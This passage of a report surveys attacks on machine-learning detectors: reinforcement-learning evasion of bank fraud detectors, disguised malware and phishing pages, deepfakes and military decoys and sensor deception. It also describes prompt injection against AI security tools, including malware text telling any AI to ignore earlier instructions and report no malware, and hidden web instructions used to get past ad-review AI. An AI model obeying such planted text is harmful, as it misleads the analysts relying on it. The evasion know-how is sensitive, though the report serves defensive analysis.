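Both of these attacks require a customer's payment history, which is harder to get than her card. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack for a thief who has cards but no records of earlier payments. It divides the features of a payment into three groups. The thief controls some of them, such as the amount. He knows others but cannot change them, such as the card number. He cannot see the third group, which the bank calculates from past payments by the same customer or at the same terminal (the device or web page that takes the card).

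FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning. For each payment, a small neural network takes the features the thief knows and produces a probability distribution over the features he controls. The program draws one set of values at random from this distribution and submits the payment. The reward is 1 if the payment passes and 0 if the detector blocks it. The proximal policy optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network to make successful kinds of payment more likely. The distribution also captures connections between features. For example, a large amount may be normal in a luxury shop and suspicious elsewhere.

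A card thief's program for evading a bank's fraud detector has to balance exploring new kinds of payment against exploiting those that have worked. A spammer can explore with a test account before sending his real messages, but each of the thief's tests is a real fraud, and a refusal may block the card. If he explores too little, he may settle for a pattern that often fails. If he explores too much, he may run out of cards, or the bank may update its detector before he has made much use of what he learned. Unlike someone who alters images to fool a classifier, he has the advantage that his payments need not look natural to a person, since bank staff see only the few that the detector rates most suspicious.

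The researchers tested the attack on a random forest and a neural network, which caught 82% and 81% of ordinary frauds in computer-generated card payments. An additional rule blocked payments with extreme values. The researchers compared the attack with the best of several simple imitation attacks, which had access to at least 1,000 genuine payments. The table gives the share of fraudulent payments that passed.

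| Detector and setting | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random forest**, thief controls all features | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| **Random forest**, both histories hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| **Neural network**, thief controls all features | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| **Neural network**, both histories hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

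These are averages from the first attempt onwards, so they understate how well the program did by the end. When the thief controlled every feature, 370 of the first 1,000 payments passed the random forest, as did 3,000 of the first 4,000, so his success rate over the last 3,000 attempts was about 88%. With both histories hidden, it was about 29%. The forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the thief gained little from 4,000 attempts. Hiding only one history gave much less protection. Over all 4,000 attempts, he succeeded in 53% with the terminal's history hidden and 74% with the customer's hidden.

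Hiding the histories did not protect the neural network. The difference between the detectors was even larger in a test on artificial data that both classified perfectly under normal conditions. When the attacker knew a quarter of the features but could not change them, and could not see another half, about 3% of attempts got past the random forest and 96% got past the neural network. On real card payments from 2013, with the same proportions, an average of 64% got past the random forest and 96% got past the neural network over 4,000 attempts.

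One possible explanation is that a suspicious history can decide the votes of many trees regardless of the amount, while in a neural network a well-chosen amount may outweigh that history. The experiments did not test this, but they do show that two detectors that perform equally well on ordinary fraud can differ greatly in how well they withstand attacks.

The tests were much simpler than a real bank's system. Half the payments in each dataset were fraudulent, compared with perhaps 0.1% to 1% in practice. The random forest's published precision on the generated data implies that it flagged about 4% of genuine payments. A bank that found this unacceptable would have to raise the threshold, which would make the thief's task easier. In other ways the tests favoured him. He got every result immediately, could make as many attempts as he wanted within the total, and faced a detector that never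 changed. According to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), researchers have developed most attacks against such fixed systems, while many real ones process a continuous stream of data. Lunghi and colleagues did not try FRAUD-RLA on a live bank, and they say it is not an immediate threat to one.

### Making attempts expensive

Whether a thief profits from learning what a detector misses depends on the cost of each attempt. Suppose he buys stolen cards for €20 each and uses each one for a single payment of €100. If he controls all the features, 45 of his first 300 payments get past the random forest, so he has taken €4,500 but spent €6,000 on cards. After 4,000 attempts, he has taken €300,000 and spent €80,000. A bank using the random forest could therefore leave him with a loss by stopping him at 300 attempts. If the bank used the neural network, the same limit would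 leave him with a profit of €15,600, because 216 of the 300 payments would have passed.

A limit on each card would not stop this thief, since he uses each card only once. The bank has to connect payments made with different cards, for example by checking whether they come from the same device. Email providers have a similar problem with test accounts. If an account can receive only 100 messages a day, 9,000 queries take 90 days with one account, but a spammer with 90 accounts can finish in one day.

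An attacker learns less from each attempt when the detector uses hidden features. Hiding both histories removes most of the benefit of learning, but fraud against the random forest is still profitable at these prices. With a 28% success rate, an attempt brings in €28 on average and costs €20. Lunghi and colleagues are now studying detectors trained to rely more on features that an attacker cannot see or control. This approach would work less well for new customers, who have little history to compare with.

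Banks can also delay their refusals or make them less informative. If a bank accepts a payment and cancels it a day later, the thief has to wait a day for each result or continue without it. If the bank uses the same message for an empty account, a cancelled card and a suspected fraud, the thief cannot tell whether to change the amount or give up on the card. Vague messages also keep honest customers from learning why their payment failed, and a delayed cancellation may come after a shop has sent the goods. The FRAUD-RLA tests included neither delays nor vague refusals, so it is uncertain how much protection they provide. Lowd and Meek likewise left open whether their search would work against a filter that gives inconsistent answers or that its owner often retrains.

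### Is secrecy a defence?

Security engineers often say that secrecy is no defence, because an opponent will eventually find out how a system works. Carminati and colleagues took this view when they designed the imitation attack. They argued that it's very hard to stop attackers from reverse-engineering any system that many banks use, and BankSealer's methods were already in print.

This is a good reason not to depend on a secret design, but it applies less well to secret data, because a stolen payment history helps a thief against only one customer, while a leaked design helps him against all the bank's customers. Lunghi and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker may know how the bank calculates its features, but not the detector's current weights or each card's payment history. A determined thief could get a card's history too, but getting thousands of them would be slow and expensive.

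The test with substitute models gives a rough idea of how much secrecy protects a detector. When Carminati and colleagues told the attacker how the bank calculated its features, the share of his payments that passed the random forest barely changed, from 60–63% to 52–65%. When they gave him an exact copy of the detector, every payment he submitted passed, because he could check each one beforehand. With the plan of five €15,000 payments per victim, the bank with the random forest never detected him, but he stole about €7.7 million, slightly less than the €8.1 million he stole without knowing anything about the detector. He stole less because he dropped about two thirds of his planned payments after checking them against the copy.

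Keeping the detector secret therefore gave little protection once the attacker had a reasonable substitute for it, although it did mean he could not attack without risk. Keeping customers' histories secret can protect more, but only if the detector uses them well, and the neural network in the FRAUD-RLA test did not.

### What automation makes cheaper

Programs already carry out much of these attacks. In the imitation attack, standard optimisation software chose the amounts and times. FRAUD-RLA used the same settings for every dataset and detector. The researchers think this makes it more dangerous, because a thief would not need to tune it for each new target. None of the attacks described here used an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps, but one could take over other tasks, such as finding shops where a stolen card might work, filling in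 payment forms and recording the results.

The effect on fraud depends on how much of an attempt's cost is labour. In the example with hidden histories, the thief took €28 per attempt and paid €20 for the card. If entering each payment by hand also costs him €10 of time, he loses €2 per attempt and has no reason to continue. If software does the same work for ten cents, he makes €7.90. He needs a new card each time in either case, so a bank that blocks cards quickly still imposes most of the cost.

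Automation also gives the bank less time to respond. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a detector's regular updates may come too slowly to stop an automated attack. Limits on attempts help because they slow attackers down whatever software they use.

Malware authors have more to gain, since they can test files in private at no risk. Their main work is changing a file that a scanner detects, and software can do this for them.

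## Disguised software, text and identities

Malware must still work after its author disguises it. Changing a program's bytes at random will probably break it, whereas slightly changing a picture's pixels still leaves a picture, and people may not notice the difference. Similarly, a phishing page, which imitates a real company's website to steal passwords, works only if visitors trust it.

### Changing features and changing the real object

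A malware detector scores a program by its features, a list of numbers that records, for example, whether the program can read text messages. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish changing these numbers from changing the program itself. They call the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space.

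Let z be a malicious program and φ the function that computes its features, so that x = φ(z). In a feature-space attack, the opponent looks for a change δ such that the detector classifies x + δ as benign. Finding δ is often easy, but the opponent needs a working program with the features x + δ, and he usually can't invert φ to get one. Such a program may not exist, and if it does, he still has to work out how to write it.

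Suppose a detector treats the use of a map service as a sign that a phone app is harmless. If a malware author adds map code, he also has to add whatever that code depends on, perhaps including a request for the phone's location, which the detector may treat as suspicious. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η. If T is the change to the program, the features of the result are:

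φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker often can't calculate them in advance. Changes to a digital image have no side effects (η = 0) because the attacker can set every pixel separately. An attack that works on images may therefore fail on software.

The researchers list four constraints on any change to a real object. The table applies them to a program and a phishing page.

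| Constraint | Malicious program | Phishing page |
|---|---|---|
| **Available changes** | The author can often add code safely but not remove it | The phisher can redesign the page but cannot use the real company's web address |
| **Preserved function** | It must still do its damage | It must still collect the password |
| **Plausibility** | It should look normal to an analyst who inspects it | It must convince the visitor |
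| **Robustness to preprocessing** | The disguise must survive tools that strip out unused code | The disguise must survive resizing or cleaning of the page's image |

They also proved that a disguise can exist only if a feature-space attack exists, meaning that some permitted change to the features gets past the detector. Such an attack guarantees that a disguise exists if the opponent can change any feature by any permitted amount, but he may succeed with much less freedom.

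The researchers evaded two Android malware detectors despite these constraints. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% of them malicious. Their software copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones and made sure the added code never ran, so the malware worked as before. One detector, DREBIN, adds up weighted features. The other, Sec-SVM, is a hardened version that spreads the weight more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. Every disguised app the software managed to produce got past the detector it was meant to evade, and producing one took a few minutes on average.

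The 100% success rate leaves out apps on which the software crashed. The attacker also knew everything about both detectors, which inspected an app's code without running it. A detector that monitors apps as they run might have caught the same malware.

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but the finished apps were hardly more unusual in size and structure than those that evaded DREBIN. One piece of borrowed code can change many features at once. Designers who measure robustness by the number of features an opponent has to change can therefore overestimate it. The hardening also reduced detection of undisguised malware in the test, from 90% with DREBIN to 69% with Sec-SVM.

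### A bypass of a commercial product

In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber found a much simpler disguise that worked against CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product then in use that classified programs with a neural network. They studied how it computed its features and noticed that it strongly favoured a particular video game, so they added text from the game to malicious files. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this got all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 past the product, as well as close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

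SC Media traced the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had exempted some of the game's files from detection, perhaps because the product kept raising false alarms on them. If so, an attempt to reduce false alarms caused the product to miss malware. The exemption depended on text that anyone could copy into malware without interfering with how it ran. Spammers had exploited the same weakness by padding their messages with common English words.

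Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal". The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) confirmed that versions from before 21 July 2019 had the flaw. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, replied that models like Cylance's need periodic retraining and that people would keep looking for new weaknesses in them. The case shows that criminals could have evaded the product, but since it was researchers who discovered the flaw, it is not evidence that any criminals did so.

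### What phishers actually do

Academic attacks on detectors often use gradients, which measure how much a small change to each feature would change the detector's score. An attacker who can compute them knows which changes will help most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, to see whether criminals use gradients. They found no case that involved them.

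The researchers then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022, about 9,000 phishing pages had scored so close to the threshold that experts had to check them. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers had used for decades, such as blurred or stretched logos.

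Simple methods also did well in a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. Query counts, the usual measure in research, therefore miss much of the human time an attack takes.

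Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven research detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. Several of the detectors look for a company's logo on a page and then check whether the web address belongs to that company. All seven did worse than their designers had reported. With an updated list of logos, Phishpedia caught 70% of the phishing pages but also flagged 16% of a set of harmless pages. PhishIntention flagged none of the harmless pages but caught only 53% of the phishing pages.

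Ji and colleagues reviewed 1,000 misses from each of six detectors. For the four that use logos, visible changes, such as a new colour or a missing logo, accounted for 35% to 76% of each detector's misses. These figures include outdated logos, which a phisher may have copied without meaning to evade detection. Without them, the range is 34% to 66%. In the other misses, the logo looked much like the real one. The researchers suspect that some phishers altered these logos subtly on purpose, but a detector can also fail to match an unaltered logo.

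They also altered logos themselves and paired the pages with lookalike web addresses. Phishpedia flagged 68% of the pages with original logos, 59% of those with subtle changes calculated to fool image-recognition models, and 53% of those with visible changes. PhishIntention's detection rate was much lower in all three groups but fell in the same order. On average, the visible changes evaded detection more often than the subtle ones, though some visible changes, such as rotating the logo, made little difference.

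A crude disguise may make the victim suspicious, however. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 470 people to judge whether webpages were genuine. Participants recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 63% of real-world phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. The evasive pages therefore fooled about a quarter fewer viewers. A phisher would still gain from the disguise if the detector would otherwise have blocked his page.

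The disguise may not explain all of this difference, because the two sets contained different pages and covered different companies. Yuan and colleagues also made their own disguised pages. People recognised 85% of those with added spelling mistakes, but only 50% to 56% of those with other changes, such as a new background. That lower rate is about the same as for ordinary phishing. All participants knew the study was about phishing, so real visitors would probably do worse.

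### How common is evasion?

None of these studies can show what share of attacks involves deliberate evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues started from 9,000 pages that their detector was unsure about, which excluded any page disguised well enough for the detector to confidently score it as harmless. Yuan and colleagues call the 9,000 pages false negatives, but according to the original presentation, experts reviewed them. Ji and colleagues took their pages from a database of reported phishing, so somebody had already recognised them. Many of the phishers may also have been trying to evade some other detector, or none.

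Public incident reports have a similar gap, because a company can't report an evasion that it never notices. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners to find incidents that the media had not covered, and concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than other security incidents, but its respondents could also report only what they had noticed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detectors. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their own presentation by admitting that they could not yet prove their claim.

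Attackers can also automate their search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the ones that work best. An investigator with only the finished file may be unable to tell whether the attacker used this method, gradients or guesswork.

There is much better evidence for a narrower claim, that simple tricks get past some detectors, including commercial ones. An attacker who can succeed with a blurred logo has little reason to try anything more sophisticated. This could change if detectors became good at catching simple tricks, or if software made sophisticated attacks just as easy.

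### Text written for the model that reads it

Language models that sort security alerts or examine suspicious files are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an opponent writes text that looks like an instruction and the model may follow it. This is possible because the model receives its owner's instructions and the evidence as a single stream of text, and the opponent may have written some of the evidence. Conventional detectors can still misjudge a file, but they aren't vulnerable to prompt injection because they don't follow instructions written in the files they examine.

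The limits on disguising a program hardly apply to text addressed to the model. The text does not have to run, so it can't break the malware, and an ordinary user never sees it. The opponent also needs to know very little about the model, because he can write the text in plain English.

Check Point Research found an early example in June 2025, when someone in the Netherlands uploaded a malicious program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many scanners. The program, which its author had named Skynet, contained a message telling any AI model to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. According to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*, Check Point gave the code to an analysis system based on a language model, which flagged it and identified the attempted injection. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls this the first documented case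 of its kind. The attempt was crude, so its failure is weak evidence of how a better-written message would do against another model.

By March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found hidden instructions on live web pages, including the first case it had observed of someone using them to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Google searched for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It mostly found pranks, experiments and attempts to improve a site's search ranking, according to a summary of Google's *AI threats in the wild*. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure covers attempts across the web, few of which may have involved security tools, and does not measure how often models followed the instructions.

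A security team could treat any text addressed to an AI model as suspicious. This makes sense for programs, since the developer of a harmless one has little reason to include text telling a scanner what to conclude. It works less well for web pages, because some site owners use such text to keep AI systems away. Unit 42's own article begins with a notice that models should not follow the commands it quotes.

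The opponent can also lie without giving any instructions. He might describe his program as a company's testing tool, or give a stolen account a name that makes its activity look like routine maintenance. These claims could still mislead a model that ignores every instruction in the evidence, as they could a human analyst. The defence is to check such claims against something the opponent did not write, such as the company's list of approved tools.

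### Synthetic faces and voices

A bank that opens accounts online often asks a new customer for a photograph of an identity document and a short video of their face. Software checks whether the two faces match. A fraudster with a stolen document can use a deepfake, which is a synthetic image, video or voice that imitates a real person. The bank therefore also needs to know whether the video is genuine, because better face matching doesn't stop a fake that is designed to match.

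Detectors that do well on older collections of fakes often fail on newer ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, collected in 2024 from social media and from users of a deepfake-detection service. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. Compared with earlier tests, the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) for leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images.

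Commercial detectors and open-source detectors given further training on the new material did better, but neither group was as accurate as human forensic analysts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents a detector of its own, notes that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on this collection. It also cites a test in which simple changes to the quality of an image or video defeated most open-source detectors.

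Most of this failure may be unintentional. A detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, and people who switch to a newer generator for better pictures avoid those traces without trying to. This still helps fraudsters. The collection may also have been unusually difficult, since people tend to send a detection service the material they can't judge for themselves.

Even 90% accuracy would be too low for many identity checks. Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 100 of them use deepfakes. A detector that catches 90% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants would flag 90 fraudsters and 9,990 honest people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be fraudsters.

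Unlike someone who finds a video on social media, a bank can control how the applicant makes the recording. Many banks use a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. Some systems look for signs of a mask, a printed photograph or a screen. Others require the person to turn their head or follow a moving light, which defeats a photograph or an old recording.

These checks help less if the fake can respond in real time. A fraudster may also replace the camera's signal with synthetic video, so there is no mask or screen to detect. The bank then has to check the phone itself to confirm that the video came from its camera. Stricter checks also turn away more honest people, such as those who have old phones or can't make the required movements.

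Voice checks have similar problems. A bank can ask a caller to repeat an unexpected phrase, which defeats a recording but not software that can generate any phrase in the customer's voice. Poor call quality can also hide small flaws in a synthetic voice. For a large transfer, the bank can hang up and call the number it already has for the customer. A fraudster who has copied only the voice will not receive that call.

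## Deception of military sensors and targeting systems

An army may want its enemy to overlook a real rocket launcher, waste a missile on a decoy, or hesitate for a minute before firing. Armies deceived human observers in these ways long before software interpreted images, and many of the old methods still work.

### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone is searching for a mobile rocket launcher near a wood. Its camera produces an image, and detection software marks a shape that stands out from the trees. Identification software classifies the shape as an enemy launcher. Planning software ranks it against other targets and recommends a weapon. Finally a commander, or in some weapons the software itself, decides whether to attack. The enemy can interfere at each step:

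| Step | What the enemy can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor** | Block or falsify the signal | Smoke, radio jamming, false satellite-navigation signals |
| **Detection** | Make the object blend into its surroundings | Netting, paint, covers that hide heat |
| **Identification** | Make one thing look like another | Decoy launchers, misleading shapes or markings |
| **Recommendation** | Distort the list of targets | Large numbers of decoys, swapping phones so that records point to the wrong person |
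| **Decision** | Leave too little time to check | Many attacks at once |

Jamming overwhelms a signal with noise, so a drone's operator usually notices that the video has frozen. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one that the receiver accepts. A drone that receives false satellite signals can report a normal position while it flies far off course.

Decoys cause false alarms, unlike camouflage, which causes misses. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that wooden copies of HIMARS, a US-made rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The count came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in a high number. Decoys help even when the enemy's software is good. If an army has 10 launchers and 30 convincing decoys, software that flags all 40 finds every launcher, but its precision is only 25%.

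A decoy has to look real on every sensor that the enemy uses. A wooden launcher may look real on an ordinary camera, but an infrared camera will show that it has no warm engine. The defender can add a heater and radar-reflecting metal, but each addition makes the decoy more expensive and slower to build.

Soldiers can also deceive a detector by behaving in ways its designers did not expect. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the detector from 300 metres away without setting it off. All eight succeeded, and none needed to know how the software worked. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a small fir tree. The test was small and informal, and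 a detector with more varied training might have caught them.

### Patterns that fool image recognition

The Belfer Center argues that machines are in one respect easier to fool than people, because a few stray marks on an object may be enough to mislead software. The inflatable tanks of 1944, by contrast, had to look like tanks to a German analyst. Researchers make these marks, called adversarial patterns, by pasting a random pattern onto photographs of a vehicle and adjusting it step by step, usually with gradients, until a detector no longer flags the vehicle.

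A pattern that works in an image file often fails on a real vehicle because the camera never records the exact colours and shapes that the researchers calculated. Distance removes fine detail. If each pixel of an aerial image covers a 10-centimetre square of ground, a pattern one metre square fills 100 pixels. From twice as far away, it fills only 25. A slanted view squashes the pattern, and shadow, mud and imperfect printing change its colours.

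Researchers can allow for some of this. Let x be a photograph of the vehicle, p the pattern and s the detector's score, and let t be a random change of distance, angle or light. Instead of lowering the score of a single image, they look for the pattern that makes the average score over many such changes as low as possible:

minimise over p: E[s(t(x, p))]

Here E is the average over the random changes. The pattern has to work moderately well in many conditions instead of perfectly in one, so it usually has to be bolder. It is also designed only for the conditions the researchers thought to include.

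In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye and colleagues printed a plastic turtle that a standard image classifier mistook for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso worked in 59 of 100. Clothing is harder because it folds. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu and colleagues modelled the folds and printed a shirt that hid its wearer from a person detector in 57% of cases, compared with 74% in digital tests. An earlier method that ignored the folds worked in 18%.

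These experiments are years old. The researchers had full access to the models they attacked and worked at short range, in conditions much easier than those on a battlefield. DARPA judged that the operational risks remained "largely unknown" when it started *SABER*, a programme to attack the military's own AI systems in realistic tests.

Paint patterns that fool a camera are less useful against a system with several sensors, since they do nothing to a radar. Suppose a vehicle's paint fools the camera 60% of the time and a separate heat cover fools an infrared sensor 60% of the time. If the two are independent, both sensors are fooled only 36% of the time. This helps the side targeting the vehicle only if either sensor alone can trigger an alarm, but that rule also combines the false alarms of both. If the software requires the sensors to agree, fooling just one is enough, and the disguise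 succeeds 84% of the time.

Russia may have used car tyres as a cheap disguise for its bombers. From 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings of bombers at Russian airfields. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many image-recognition models to identify a plane. She gave no measured success rate, and some observers thought the tyres were there to protect the aircraft from small drones. If they were a disguise, Russia's air force, like the phishers who stretched a logo, made a simple change instead of calculating the best one.

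### Rapid adaptation in Ukraine

Jamming disrupted satellite guidance early in the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but 6% of the time after six weeks of Russian adaptation.

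Small drones had a similar problem. In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and named Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that most drones are vulnerable to jamming because they depend on a continuous radio link to a person who flies them, finds the target and orders the strike. The link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or hills and approaches the jammer on the vehicle it is attacking.

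During 2024, Ukrainian units began using drones that can finish an attack without a link to the pilot. The pilot marks a target on the video, and software on the drone tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it. Russia also developed drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. Ukrainian specialists examined a captured one in March 2024. By early 2025, Russian crews were using these cable-guided drones heavily against supply roads in the Ukrainian-held part of Russia's Kursk region, and Ukraine was fielding its own.

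| Guidance | What it gains | How the enemy can respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite navigation** | Needs no link to a pilot | Jam or falsify the satellite signals |
| **Radio control** | A person can recognise a decoy and turn away | Jam the link |
| **Software that follows a chosen target** | Survives jamming near the end of the flight | Use smoke, or hide the target before the drone gets close |
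| **Fibre-optic cable** | Offers no radio signal to jam or detect | Hang nets over roads, shoot the drone, or break the cable |

The cable's spool adds weight and limits the drone's range, and the cable can catch on trees. During 2025 both armies covered long stretches of road with netting, which works however the drone is guided. As more drones find targets by image, armies can no longer rely on jamming to stop them, so visual camouflage becomes more useful again.

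The evidence that self-guidance works is weaker than the evidence that armies want it. In an earlier CSIS report, published in March 2025, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The report drew on interviews with people in Ukraine's military and drone industry, who had reason to believe in the technology, and did not include tests of the drones. A fair comparison would require evidence that drones with and without autonomous navigation flew against similar targets under similar jamming.

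Manufacturers' claims of full autonomy need even more caution. CSIS wrote in mid-2026 that despite "the marketing noise" nobody had fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission by itself. It considered Russia's V2U the closest, but later in the same analysis it wrote that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems. Ukrainian military intelligence published a description of captured V2Us in June 2025, but Ukraine is a party to the war. CSIS is more consistent about narrower functions, and describes target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine.

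The pressure to automate comes partly from a shortage of people. According to CSIS, a single attack by a small drone can occupy three to six people, and drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Russia also exploits the limited attention of Ukraine's air defence crews. In October 2025 it launched about 5,300 long-range Shahed-type drones, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile. A year earlier, an Associated Press investigation reported that more than half of the drones Russia was sending were unarmed decoys. Firing at every drone uses up ammunition, but ignoring any of them may let a bomb through.

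### Missed attacks and mistaken strikes

Designers of military detectors have to balance misses, which endanger the people the detector protects, against false alarms, which can lead to strikes on civilians or friendly troops. The Patriot, a US system that fires at aircraft and missiles, illustrated both sides of this trade-off during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, probably because its equipment had failed. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had received little training on false alarms. On 2 April Patriot missiles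 destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in a January 2005 summary of its review that Patriot units had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties that about 60 Patriot units could observe, so there were millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is a tiny false alarm rate, but enemy missiles were so rare that two of the eleven objects the Patriot units engaged were friendly aircraft.

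The board found that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that Patriot units lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also criticised the way Patriot worked largely automatically, with operators who had learned to trust the software. This made sense against a heavy missile attack, but most of the objects in the sky over Iraq were friendly. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

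Iraqi missile attacks had given the crews reason to expect more attacks, but Iraqi forces did not fake a signal in either case. An enemy who jammed the identification signals could cause the same mistake deliberately.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The software reportedly scored each person by how closely their data resembled those of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% had been correctly identified, after which the army approved wider use.

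This is a precision of 90%, though reports often describe it as a 10% error rate. It does not measure the false alarm rate or how many militants the system missed. If the sample represented all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly, but the real number could be higher or lower. Abraham's sources said commanders who wanted more targets lowered the threshold, which would normally reduce precision. The 90% figure also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant.

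Militants' precautions could cause some errors. A militant who expects surveillance may give his phone to a relative and use another one. If the software follows the phone, suspicion falls on the relative, who has done nothing.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' accounts agree on many points, but outsiders can't check them, or the army's denial, without the records. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that civilian deaths soared as Israel used AI to track targets, which fuelled fears that the tools contributed. The deaths alone cannot show how much of the harm came from the software and how much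 from decisions about which strikes to allow.

### When a person has seconds to check

One of Abraham's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. An officer working that fast would have time to notice an obvious mismatch but not to question the evidence behind the score.

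Speed is also a selling point. At a US-led exercise in Morocco in May 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (2026) that his team had made a targeting decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. The team used software from the US company Palantir, and a person approved the target. His comparison is based on recollection and covers speed, not accuracy. Some of the extra time in the older process was probably wasted on searching and passing messages, but some of it may have allowed a second person to notice a mistake.

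Human review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the software did not use. If he sees only the same image and a label reading "launcher", a decoy that fooled the software may fool him too. People also tend to accept recommendations from a machine that is usually right, which is known as automation bias. A crew that expects a missile to arrive in a minute has another reason to accept the machine's warning, because rejecting a correct one could kill them. Large numbers of decoys make these problems worse, as they do for security analysts. If software recommends 100 targets an hour to one officer, he has an average of 36 seconds for each.

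NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that the military's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions. Both accounts could be accurate, since the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described present practice.

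### What US policy requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still listed this version as the latest in June 2026. That month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The requirements below come from the 2023 text.

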